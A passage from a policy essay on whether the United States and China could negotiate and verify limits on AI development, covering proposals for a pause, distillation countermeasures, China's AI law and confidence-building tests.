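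The Institute for Progress therefore recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This seems sensible, since engineers can work on verification before leaders decide whether they want a deal. Lifland wants development slowed for years, far longer than the American lead, so he would pause research and start negotiating at once. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

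Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI risk company Gladstone AI, doubt that negotiations will get that far in normal times. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect a deal only after an AI accident kills people, when Trump and Xi might negotiate directly. They may be too pessimistic about smaller agreements, which don't all need a treaty. But if they are right, developing verification methods is more urgent, because there would be no time to do it during a crisis.

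### How to find out whether China would reciprocate

Much of China's response can be tested, though the debate often treats it as a matter of character. Anthropic has begun hiding more of its models' reasoning and blocking suspicious requests, and says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen in 2027. If the gap stays at about seven months, either distillers have found a way around the new barriers or they never needed the data as much as the Institute for Progress thought. In either case, a long American slowdown would be riskier.

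China's AI law, once its text is available, will be another test of whether China is willing to restrain its own developers. A requirement that they test their models for loss of control and withhold any that fail would be strong evidence, because China would be giving something up whatever the United States did. The evidence would be stronger still if the rule covered open models, which Chinese companies rely on to win users abroad. A law that mostly regulates content would be very little evidence.

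If China used the hotline to report an embarrassing accident that the United States hadn't already discovered, that would be a better sign of cooperation than any number of meetings. A similar call from the United States would be just as good a sign, but China has reason to doubt that Trump would make one.

The most direct way to test whether China would accept limits on AI is to offer it some. Its failure to match Anthropic's six-week delay is almost no evidence either way, because American companies have so far slowed down on their own and Washington has not proposed a limit that would bind both countries. The United States could propose something small and checkable, such as compulsory DNA screening or a joint trial in which inspectors from both countries verify a training run on a harmless model. A refusal would support Sacks. If China accepted, that wouldn't prove it would agree to slow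 down, but both countries would get some practice in checking each other before they had to rely on it.
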